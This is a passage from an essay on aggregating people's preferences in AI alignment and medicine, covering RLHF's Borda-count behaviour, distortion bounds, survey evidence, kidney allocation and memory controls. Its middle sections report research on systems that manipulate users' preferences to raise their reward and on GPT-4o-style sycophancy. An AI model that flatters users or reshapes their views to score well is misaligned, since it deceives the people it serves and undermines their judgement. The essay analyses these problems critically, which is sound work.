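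Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive this for two people with little more than coin tosses. Suppose treatment has a utility of *r* to Ruth and *c* to Colin, and missing out has a utility of 0 to each. In one gamble, heads means that both get treatment and tails means that neither does. In another, heads means that only Ruth gets it and tails means that only Colin does. Each patient has an even chance of treatment in both gambles, so the gambles are equally good for each of them and, by unanimity, equally good overall. The value of treating both must therefore equal the value of treating Ruth alone plus the value of treating Colin alone. When only Ruth's outcome is at stake, the planner has to follow her scale, which makes treating her worth *r* times some weight. The same goes for Colin, so

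W = w_R × *r* + w_C × *c*

A critic can object to treating the gambles as equal. The second guarantees that only one patient gets treatment, while the first gives both the same outcome however the coin lands. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first, even though neither patient does. Other critics reject the axioms of expected utility.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. The unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so multiplying all of Ruth's numbers by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but gives her ten times as much influence on the sum. Suppose the hospital can buy only one of the two treatments and must give it to both patients. A is worth 12 healthy months to Ruth and 19.2 to Colin, and B is worth 13.5 to each. If their months count equally, A wins by 31.2 to 27. If one of Ruth's healthy months counts for more than 3.8 of Colin's, B wins.

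No interview can settle that ratio, because neither the standard gamble nor the time trade-off involves Ruth comparing her months with Colin's. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't help either. If Colin is almost indifferent between the clinic's three improvements and Ruth can't attend at all without evening appointments, rescaling sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, which removes the difference in how much the choice matters to them.

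Health systems that add up utilities avoid this problem by deciding to count a year of full health the same for everyone. This is a reasonable principle of fairness, and a hospital could adopt it for Ruth and Colin. But it is an ethical decision about how to treat people, so a patient can dispute it without being wrong about the data.

### What pooled comparisons lose

RLHF collects choices instead of asking people for utilities, and it usually pools those choices without recording who made each one. Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a medical question. Sixty prefer the detailed answer by 0.1 units of utility, and 40, who can't follow it, prefer the plain one by 0.6. Assume for now that these numbers are on a common scale. If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, the detailed answer wins by 60 to 40. But the plain answer gives more total utility, because compared with the detailed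 one, its supporters gain 40 × 0.6 = 24 and the others lose only 60 × 0.1 = 6.

Mistakes can restore some of the lost information. The formula for discrete choice experiments allows for mistakes and multiplies the gap in utility by a number β, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. At β = 5, the 60 people choose the detailed answer only 62 per cent of the time, because they hardly care, while the 40 choose the plain one 95 per cent of the time. The plain answer wins 61 per cent of all comparisons. At β = 20, the 60 people make fewer mistakes, and the detailed answer wins 53 per cent of comparisons. A developer that pays its raters to be more careful could therefore train its model to give the less valuable answer.

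Combining users' preferences can favor a wealthy majority over poorer users. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Most customers have slightly less to read, but the others could lose their chance of a degree.

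They call anything that influences raters' choices but isn't available to the reward model "hidden context", which here is income. They prove that, when raters compare randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility under favourable conditions, for instance when individual departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. But the two rankings can differ even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. More data doesn't solve this, because no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities.

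Developers who use RLHF therefore inherit the weaknesses of the Borda count. The scores can depend on which other answers the engineers include in the comparisons, just as where patients ranked faster test results decided whether evenings or visits won. Raters can also gain by lying. The two patients who moved results above evenings got their favourite, home visits, and would have had reason to do so even if they preferred evenings to results. The Borda count also gives extreme preferences less weight, which hurts the students who need the grant but can be useful because it limits the influence of a few fanatics.

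Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher for 25 per cent of the prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Using the low end of each predicted range cut this to 13 per cent, but made the model slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. The models are old now, but developers can still use the method to see where raters disagree, which a single score hides, though not to decide whose preference should take priority.

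### How far the result can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss. The distortion of a training method is the best average utility that any model could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method does achieve, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get only half of what was possible. When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

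(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and about 5 at β = 10.

Their proof uses a population in which the comparisons provide no information. In an example with β = 5, 19.9 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the others has 0.080. But votes split evenly between every pair of answers, so no method can identify the special answer from them. The first group's difference in utility is ten times as large as the second's, but its probability of choosing the answer it prefers is only about four times as far above 50 per cent, because that probability can't exceed 100 per cent.

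RLHF does worse than this minimum. Its worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large, roughly twice the best possible. The distortion can be far higher when developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do. A reward model mainly fits the most common comparisons in its training data. Suppose raters nearly always compare two unusual answers with a popular third one and seldom with each other. If the limit on retraining stops the trained model from giving the popular answer, it must choose between the other two using scores that barely reflect which of them people prefer. In such cases the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

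An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. For Ruth, Colin and Mina, it would pick each improvement a third of the time. This is a fair way to resolve the group's circular preferences, but a clinic that has to hire staff can't keep changing its choice.

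All these figures are worst cases, and they assume that everyone has the same β and that utilities are comparable between people. A developer can't rule these cases out, but the figures are weak evidence of how much today's users lose.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid part of the loss by giving different groups different answers. If half the users value only one answer and half value only another, any fixed mixture of the two gives an average value of 0.5, while giving each group its favourite gives 1. Their method, GLHF, learns from one comparison per person and works even when people belong to several groups. It extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group at once, and it comes close to perfect for groups whose members share a favourite.

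GLHF and Nash learning were tested on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that fared worst under each method, average distortion was 1.08 with GLHF, 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning. The single policy that Nash learning produced from everybody's preferences therefore served its worst-off group less well than random choice did. In a second test, with answers to a science question and ratings written by a language model, random choice did much worse, at 1.74 against 1.07 for GLHF.

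The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement, using features such as age, gender and expertise, which are acceptable for coffee. In medicine, a system that gave Ruth whatever most women of her age prefer would repeat, on a smaller scale, the mistake of relying on the population average. Groups are a sensible starting point for a patient who has said nothing about her preferences, but they are a poor substitute for her record.

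### What 1,500 people asked for

These results assume that people disagree. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines how people disagree about chatbots, using PRISM, a survey unrelated to the VALUEPRISM cases. PRISM covers 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries, though few are from Africa or South America. Earlier research mostly used the survey's ratings of chatbot replies. This paper instead analyzes answers to an open question that asked people to write two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave.

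One researcher read all the replies and then labelled each for about 50 values, marking whether the person wanted the value, rejected it or had mixed feelings. A second person independently labelled a tenth of the replies, and a language model labelled them all for comparison. The two people agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49), and the first had seen the model's labels before finishing her own, so small differences between values mean little.

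Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. People who explained what they meant by truth wanted different things, including every side of a question, the consensus of experts, peer-reviewed findings, and facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. A chatbot couldn't satisfy all of them with one answer about a disputed treatment.

| Value | Wanted it | Mixed feelings | Rejected it |
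|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Adapting to the user or situation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Some people wanted warmth and emotional support, and one was happy with "a false compassion". Others found a human-sounding machine creepy or worried that it would replace human relationships. One person described how a chatbot's guardrails had led it to refuse to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Many people also set conditions, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it, which a choice between two replies can't express directly.

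The survey captured what came to mind first, so it is hard to interpret what respondents left out. The half who didn't mention truth presumably don't want a chatbot to lie to them. Clear opposition is better evidence of conflict, but fewer people expressed it. The 76 who rejected human-like behaviour are 5 per cent of the sample. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such preferences. Siththaranjan and Gölz's results support that, but the survey didn't involve training or testing a reward model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also link chatbots' persistent errors to the way developers collect feedback. Their evidence includes two conversations in which users picked the reply with the most mistakes. These examples are suggestive but far too few to show a cause.

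### Ways to settle a disagreement

Some of these disputes need no compromise, because one user can have a warm chatbot and another a cold one. Others require one, and each method of reaching it has a drawback, as the example of the detailed and plain answers shows. Suppose the detailed answer is worth 0.6 to each of the 60 people and 0.2 to each of the 40, while the plain answer is worth 0.5 to each of the 60 and 0.8 to each of the 40. A third, compromise answer is worth 0.52 to everybody.

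| Method | Answer given | Total utility | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Plain | 62 | Any protection for people who lose out |
| Majority vote | Detailed | 44 | Strength of preference |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Compromise | 52 | Larger gains for everyone else |
| Matching the spread of opinion | Detailed 60% of the time, plain 40% | 51.2 on average | Consistency |
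| Bargaining | Depends on what happens without a deal | 44 or 62 here | Independence from people's starting positions |
| Individual settings | Detailed for the 60, plain for the 40 | 68 | A common answer |

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed the worst-off rule for language models in 2024, under the name MaxMin-RLHF. It protects a minority that RLHF would ignore. In this example it ranks the compromise above the plain answer because the 60 people get 0.52 instead of 0.5, even though the 40 each lose 0.28. It also needs a common scale to judge who is worst off, and its result depends on how the developer divides people into groups.

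Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, also in 2024, described models whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it would make a patient's advice depend on chance, and asking again might produce the opposite recommendation. They also described models that set out the whole range of reasonable views in a single answer. That suits a question about values, but a hospital that has to set its visiting hours can't adopt every view.

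People can also vote on rules and let the model apply them. Saffron Huang and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, trained a model on principles that members of the American public had proposed and voted on. Voting on rules takes less effort than voting on answers, and discussion beforehand lets people hear how a rule would disadvantage someone else. But rules are less precise: nearly everyone would vote for "be truthful", and the PRISM replies show how much people can disagree about what that means. A public vote in one country also leaves out users in other countries.

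An advantage of bargaining is that it doesn't need a common scale. In the mathematician John Nash's version, the parties pick the option with the highest product of gains, each measured from what that party would get without a deal. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. Suppose each group has one negotiator, and without a deal the 60 people would get 0.4 each and the 40 would get 0.1. The gains from the plain answer are 0.1 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.07, compared with about 0.05 for the compromise and 0.02 for the detailed answer. Now suppose the 60 people have an alternative elsewhere worth 0.5. They gain nothing from the plain answer, so its product falls to zero and the detailed answer wins. In a hospital, patients who could afford private care would have the same kind of bargaining advantage.

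Individual settings have the highest total because nobody has to give way. Hannah Kirk and colleagues call the sensible form of this "personalisation within bounds", in which users adjust the model as they like within limits that the community sets. This works for warmth, length and most of the conditions that people wrote in PRISM, but the group still has to use one of the other methods to agree on the limits. Adults who turn off warnings about violent fiction mainly affect themselves, but other people could be harmed if users could turn off the model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon.

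Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed removing even that remaining conflict by having a superintelligent system run a separate simulated universe for each person, shaped to that person's values. Nobody would need to compromise. Avoiding aggregation entirely would take this much separation. The proposal depends on technology that doesn't exist, and the simulations would still rely on shared computers and whoever controls them. It also can't satisfy preferences about other people. Ruth wants to be at her daughter's wedding, and a simulated daughter with no feelings wouldn't be what she wants. If the simulated daughter did have feelings, she would have her own preferences for the system to take into account.

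### When there is only one kidney

Individual settings can't decide who receives a scarce organ, because every patient would set the system to choose them. In kidney exchanges, that decision can fall to an algorithm. These exchanges serve patients who have a willing donor with the wrong blood or tissue type, and they arrange swaps so that each patient receives a compatible kidney from another patient's donor. Suppose the first pair can swap with either the second or the third, but those two can't swap with each other. Either swap produces two transplants and leaves one patient waiting. An algorithm that maximises the number of transplants could select either swap, so the way it breaks ties determines which patient waits.

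In a 2020 paper, Rachel Freedman and colleagues used the public's preferences to break such ties. They first asked people which characteristics of patients ought to matter. Other participants then chose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. The researchers turned those choices into weights and built them into the algorithm, which applied them only when two plans would produce the same number of transplants. Participants generally favoured patients who were younger, drank less and had no other serious illness.

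Using these weights is more open than a tie-break buried in the code, and it doesn't reduce the total number of transplants. But the weights come from pooled comparisons, which have the problems already described. If half the participants think drinking should count heavily and half think it shouldn't count at all, the algorithm applies a moderate penalty that neither half supports. The participants also weren't the patients in the queue, and a majority of healthy adults may be too quick to penalise an illness they don't expect to have. It would be fairer to decide first which characteristics are legitimate, through a process that includes patients, and only then ask how much each should count.

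The choice of method matters as much as the weights. Suppose the second patient would live 15 years with a kidney and 5 without, and the third would live 6 years with one and 2 without. Maximising total years gives the kidney to the second patient, who gains 10 years instead of the third patient's 4. The worst-off rule gives it to the third, who would otherwise live only 2 years. A lottery respects both patients equally by giving each an even chance, but the expected total is three years lower than the maximum. Measuring survival times more accurately would not settle which rule to use.

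Each patient's own record still matters once the rule is in place. One patient may accept a kidney from an older donor to get off dialysis soon, while another would rather wait for a younger donor. The exchange can follow both preferences by leaving out swaps that a patient would refuse, so that it doesn't plan around transplants that won't happen.

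## When a person's preferences are a poor guide

A patient who tells a kidney exchange to leave out older donors may be mistaken about how long an older kidney lasts. The exchange would follow her preference anyway, and she might spend another year on dialysis as a result. Critics of optimising individual preferences worry about errors like this, and about systems that change what people want, flatter them, or serve them at other people's expense.

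### Misinformed, short-sighted and adapted preferences

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) distinguishes what people choose from what they would want if they were rational and informed. Ruth may have rated heavy side effects at 0.5 because she believes nobody can treat the nausea. Suppose medication would control most of it, and she would rate the result at 0.7. Treatment A would then score 24 × 0.7 = 16.8 against 13.5 for B, so choosing B would be a mistake by her own standards.

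People also give extra weight to whatever is happening now. Suppose an injection reduces Ruth's comfort by 10 units on the day and increases it by 15 units a month later, and she counts anything that isn't happening today at half its value. A week beforehand, she compares a loss of 5 with a gain of 7.5 and agrees to the injection. On the day, she compares a loss of 10 with a gain of 7.5 and refuses. Both are her real preferences, and a system has to choose between them.

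People also adapt their preferences to what is available, a harder problem associated with Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Perhaps Colin rates heavy side effects at 0.8 because he has lived with untreated pain for ten years and no longer expects to feel well. A system that takes his rating at face value gives him the harsher treatment because his earlier care was inadequate.

The usual reply is to follow a person's informed or reflective preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more or thought longer. This works best for factual mistakes, because a doctor can tell Ruth about the medication and ask again. She can also decide in advance whether to let herself cancel injections on the day. But Colin may have no false beliefs to correct. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, therefore treats informed preferences as only a partial solution.

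Somebody also has to define "informed". It could mean that Ruth has read the survival figures, or that she has lived with the side effects for a month, which she can't do before choosing. Whoever sets the definition can use it to overrule the patient. An insurer could claim that a fully informed Colin would be content with the cheaper treatment. It is safer to use the idea of an informed preference as a reason to ask the patient again. For example, Colin's doctor could treat his pain first and then repeat the question.

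### Raising the score by changing the person

Information about nausea medication could raise Ruth's rating, but so could a month of skilful persuasion. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse systems that can affect the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a system in state *s* takes an action *a*, moves to a new state and receives a reward from a fixed formula. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ, which depends on θ, and the action affects the next θ as well as the next *s*:

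T(s_t+1, θ_t+1 | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Here T is the probability of each new pair of states. In the paper's example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first, so the first step scores −100. Once he has changed, he values each further step at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total after *H* steps is −100 + 100(*H* − 1), which is positive from the third step onwards. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment, and plans at least three steps ahead, will therefore convert him.

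Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. If the change would raise the person's average long-run score above the highest it could reach otherwise, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Ruth's best available score is 13.5. If a system talked her into Colin's rating of 0.8, her best score would rise to 19.2 even though the treatments had not improved.

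Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to remedy this by choosing more carefully which preferences count, and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences used to score the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Ignores what she wanted before the system changed her |
| Those she had at the start | Can lock in early views, or make her unhappy later |
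| Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still reward influence |
| Her current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
| Her current ones, looking only one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
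| Every set she could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Allows only inaction in Bob's case |

Acting on a person's initial preferences can fail, even though it seems the safest option. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that optimized for that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. RLHF is closer to using the preferences a person ends up with, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore be rewarded for persuading them that a poor answer is good.

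Carroll and colleagues leave room for systems to influence people, since people use tutors and therapists partly in order to change. But the mathematics can't identify good influence. Ruth's rating might rise from 0.5 to 0.8 because a salesman wore her down or because she met patients who cope well, and the numbers would be the same. Their best reply is that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count, so an AI system might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

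### Preferences about being influenced

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to restrict the system with "meta-preferences", which concern how a person's preferences may change. The system would still try to improve its estimate of her well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

- It doesn't set her immediate wants against her deeper values (inner coherence).
- She approves of the course of events when she looks back (reflective endorsement).
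- It shifts her preferences only so far (bounded influence).
- It doesn't add to the factual errors behind her preferences (epistemic integrity).
- It keeps her options open when it is unsure what she wants (empowerment under uncertainty).

To measure influence, they compare the person's expected preferences with those she would have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. If Δ_t is the gap at time *t*, the system must satisfy

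Σ Δ_t ≤ B and Δ_t ≤ δ

where B limits the total over the whole period and δ limits the gap at any one time.

Suppose Ruth's rating would stay at 0.5 without the system, and the limit δ is 0.1. Persuasion that moved her to 0.57 would stay within the limit but take her past the break-even point of 0.5625 and change her treatment. Accurate information about nausea medication might move her to 0.7, which would exceed the limit. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the system was right to cause it. The limit on the total, B, also counts a lasting change again at every step. With daily steps and B set at 1, a permanent gap of 0.07 would exceed that limit after 15 days, even if Ruth was glad of the change.

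Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as scoring by preferences at the end. A patient the system has won over will approve of what it did, so the other conditions would have to prevent the manipulation. Kanwal and Tran do not settle how to measure preferences, which baseline to use or how strict the limits should be. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

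Kanwal and Tran chose the five conditions themselves, so the system would not be following Ruth's own limits. A hospital could ask her what limits she wants. She might say, "Give me facts and other patients' experiences, but don't argue for a treatment." This rule limits how the system may influence her rather than how much, and an auditor could read transcripts to check whether the system followed it. She would need to set the rule early, because a system that can change her preferences could also change her views on persuasion.

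### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

A company can unintentionally train a system to please people in ways that harm them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

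OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal 1 − *w*, the flattering answer wins when

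0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

which means that *w* is above one third.

The small group of users who tried the update before its release liked it, and the standard evaluations generally looked good, but no test used to approve a launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it doesn't show whether he is right.

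Later research suggests the problem extends well beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be at fault, but on average the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

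The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who used the sycophantic one felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured people's intentions, not what they did afterwards. The researchers also chose fairly ambiguous conflicts, so some of those people may have been in the right.

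Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. One said "it wasn't me".

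The best reply is that a thumbs-up shows whether someone liked an answer, not what she wants to happen in her life. Ruth's record ranks outcomes. Flattering her doesn't raise the score of a system that maximises her healthy months, unless its developer also rewards it for her approval. She could also add an entry asking it to tell her when she is wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* takes a similar approach, promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities. But a user who picks a supportive personality may get more of the same flattery, and a system could raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people.

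Developers can also reward honesty separately. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5 describes a training signal aimed at reducing sycophancy. Sycophancy still varies between models and with the user's wording. On the posts about personal conflicts used in *SWAY* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model had a sycophancy score of 0.20 when the user made a moderately confident statement and 0.04 when the user asked a question. A Mistral model scored 0.68 and 0.52 under the same two conditions.

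Overcorrecting is also risky. Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may genuinely want to defer to an adviser, and that a model that replaces a user's values with its own also disempowers her, even if the aim is to help her.

### Harm to others and shared resources

Even a well-informed, stable and accurately recorded preference can be a bad one to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers not to wear a mask, sparing himself an inconvenience but making another person severely ill. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant should dissuade a user who angrily wishes harm on someone, and should be allowed to refuse a request to harm someone directly. This follows John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others.

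Shared resources create a less obvious conflict, because each person's choice does very little damage. In the earlier example of antibiotics for a cough that would clear up anyway, suppose 1,000 patients each gain 1 unit of comfort from the drug, and each prescription leaves every patient 0.002 units worse off because it makes resistant infections more likely. A patient who takes the drug gains 1 − 0.002 = 0.998, so a system serving her alone recommends it. If all 1,000 patients take it, each ends up with 1 − (1,000 × 0.002) = −1. Everybody is worse off than if nobody had taken it, although each system followed its patient's preferences.

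This is the strongest case for limits that an individual can't switch off. Different institutions are suited to setting different limits. A company can refuse to let its model help with an attack, and a clinician can judge whether a particular cough needs antibiotics. A public body needs to set the rules for a whole health system, because a hospital that cuts antibiotic prescriptions on its own gets all the complaints but only a small part of the benefit.

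Defenders of individual preferences can reply that people often care about others, and that a full record of their preferences would include this. In the antibiotic example, a patient would refuse the drug if she gave harm to others at least half the weight she gave harm to herself. Some patients would, but the drugs would still lose their effect if most didn't. A better reply is that whoever sets the limits has interests too. An insurer can describe any refusal to pay as protecting shared funds. That is a good reason to make the limits public and let patients challenge them, but limits are still needed.

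### Norms that suit the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these problems come from treating preferences as the target. They argue that a system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant stays aware that it may misunderstand the person it is helping, admits when a choice has no clear answer, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests. It still has to learn what she prefers, but it uses her preferences as information about how to help her.

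They argue that developers already partly work this way. A rater who marks an answer as helpful or harmless is usually judging it against a standard rather than reporting what she would like for herself. Maximising a score is still reasonable in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price.

The proposal requires people to agree, which may be hard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on a few rules more easily than on a ranking of every outcome, and can use separate systems where their choices barely affect others. Where nobody has negotiated a rule, a system could follow the one that people would have agreed to, but this gives a lot of power to whoever decides what that rule would be.

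A role can also have more than one set of norms. Li observes that nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for the patient, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment. She also warns that asking communities to work out their own norms burdens them and favours those with the institutions to do it. If only doctors took part, the norms could return to "doctor knows best", so patients would need a real say.

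### Ruth and Colin under role-based norms

Suppose patients, clinicians and a public insurer agree that a medical assistant should correct factual mistakes, avoid arguing for a treatment, leave close decisions to the patient and stay within a published spending limit. The table compares this assistant with a system that only maximises the patient's recorded score.

| Situation | System that maximises the score | Assistant that follows the norms |
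|---|---|---|
| Ruth is well informed and settled on 0.5 | B | B |
| Colin is well informed and settled on 0.8 | A | A, if it is within the spending limit |
| Ruth's 0.5 assumes that nobody can treat the nausea | B | Explains the medication and asks again |
| Ruth moves to 0.6 after the software argues for A | A | Has a doctor discuss the change with her first |
| Ruth can't choose between the treatments | Whichever scores higher | Describes both and leaves the choice to her |
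| A costs more than the insurer will pay for Colin's gain | A | B, while telling Colin that A would suit him better |

The norms change how the assistant reaches a decision more often than they change the decision. In the first five rows, the patient's view still determines the treatment once she has the facts and time to think.

Only the spending limit overrides a settled preference. Treatment A gives Colin 5.7 more healthy months than B for an extra $60,000, or about $126,000 per healthy year. If the insurer pays up to $100,000 per healthy year, he gets B. But the calculation uses his own rating, and a patient who rated heavy side effects at 0.87 would qualify for A, so Colin would have a reason to exaggerate how well he tolerates them. The insurer could prevent this by using the population average of 0.65. That would put the cost of A at about $343,000 per healthy year and rule it out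 for everyone, including patients for whom it would be worth the money.

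## User controls and duties on the company

Colin can challenge the insurer's use of a population average only if he knows about it. The norms in the last example would protect him only if the company behind the assistant followed them. Settings that let him control his record could help, and so could rules that bind the company regardless of his settings.

Users who control a record of their preferences can read it, correct it, override a particular decision, and take the record to another provider. Suppose Ruth's record says that she wants to be at the wedding. Reading the record lets her see that the entry exists, and correcting it lets her change the date. An override lets her choose treatment B this time without changing the entry. If she can take the record to a rival service, the first company risks losing her when it ignores what she wrote.

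### Memory in chatbots

ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can open a summary of what the system remembers, but the summary may omit details. The list of sources that sometimes appears under an answer may also be incomplete. A user who has mentioned an illness could find nothing about it in the summary and still get answers that reflect it.

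She can type corrections into the summary. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved memory fully, she has to delete both the memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, then check the summary, her other chats, her files and any connected apps. She can turn off all personalization for a single conversation by opening a temporary chat and choosing "Unpersonalized" before she starts.

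OpenAI has been replacing its list of saved memories with a summary that the system keeps updating. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a way to pin exact memories so that the system can't rewrite or merge them. In a record like Ruth's, a summary might reduce "wants to be at her daughter's wedding in May" to "values family".

A system that records a user's preferences accurately also has to follow them in its answers. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3 per cent in 2025 to 71.3 per cent in 2026. The newer system presumably still missed more than a quarter of the preferences in the company's test.

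OpenAI turns the newer memory feature off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells customers not to enter protected health information when they use it, because its health-privacy agreement with them doesn't cover the feature. A hospital would therefore have to store Ruth's treatment preferences somewhere else.

Claude's memory is easier to read and move. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how users can view the memory in the form the model receives it, say what to change or remove, and copy it out as text. To import a memory, they paste a prompt into their old assistant asking it to list everything it has stored and confirm that the list is complete, but nobody else checks the list. Anthropic calls imports experimental. Because it designed Claude's memory to focus on work, Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, such as Ruth's wedding,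 though she could add it again by hand.

Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar method and also explains how users can upload their full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude. Google uses the imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models. Someone who leaves one company over privacy could therefore give their entire chat history to another.

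As of April 2026, Google did not offer the import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, even though people there have a legal right to data portability. Under Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, they can obtain the data they have provided in a machine-readable form. National data protection authorities enforce this right and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. European regulators read the right as covering a person's recorded activity but not the conclusions a company draws from it. Ruth could therefore take her chats but not necessarily the profile a company had built from them, and a profile stored as a learned vector would be useless to another provider anyway.

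### Controls on social feeds

Instagram now shows users some of what it has inferred about them. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes "Your Algorithm", an AI-generated list of the topics that influence a user's recommendations. Users can type in topics they want to see more or less of. Since June 2026 the feature has covered the main feed, Reels and Explore, and a label such as "From Running" shows which interest led to a recommended post.

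YouTube lets some American users describe the feed they want in a sentence, such as guided meditations under ten minutes for unwinding after work. Each person can have one such feed at a time, and it expires after 30 days without use. PPC Land reports that the feature requires watch and search history to be on, so people who turned those off for privacy can't use it.

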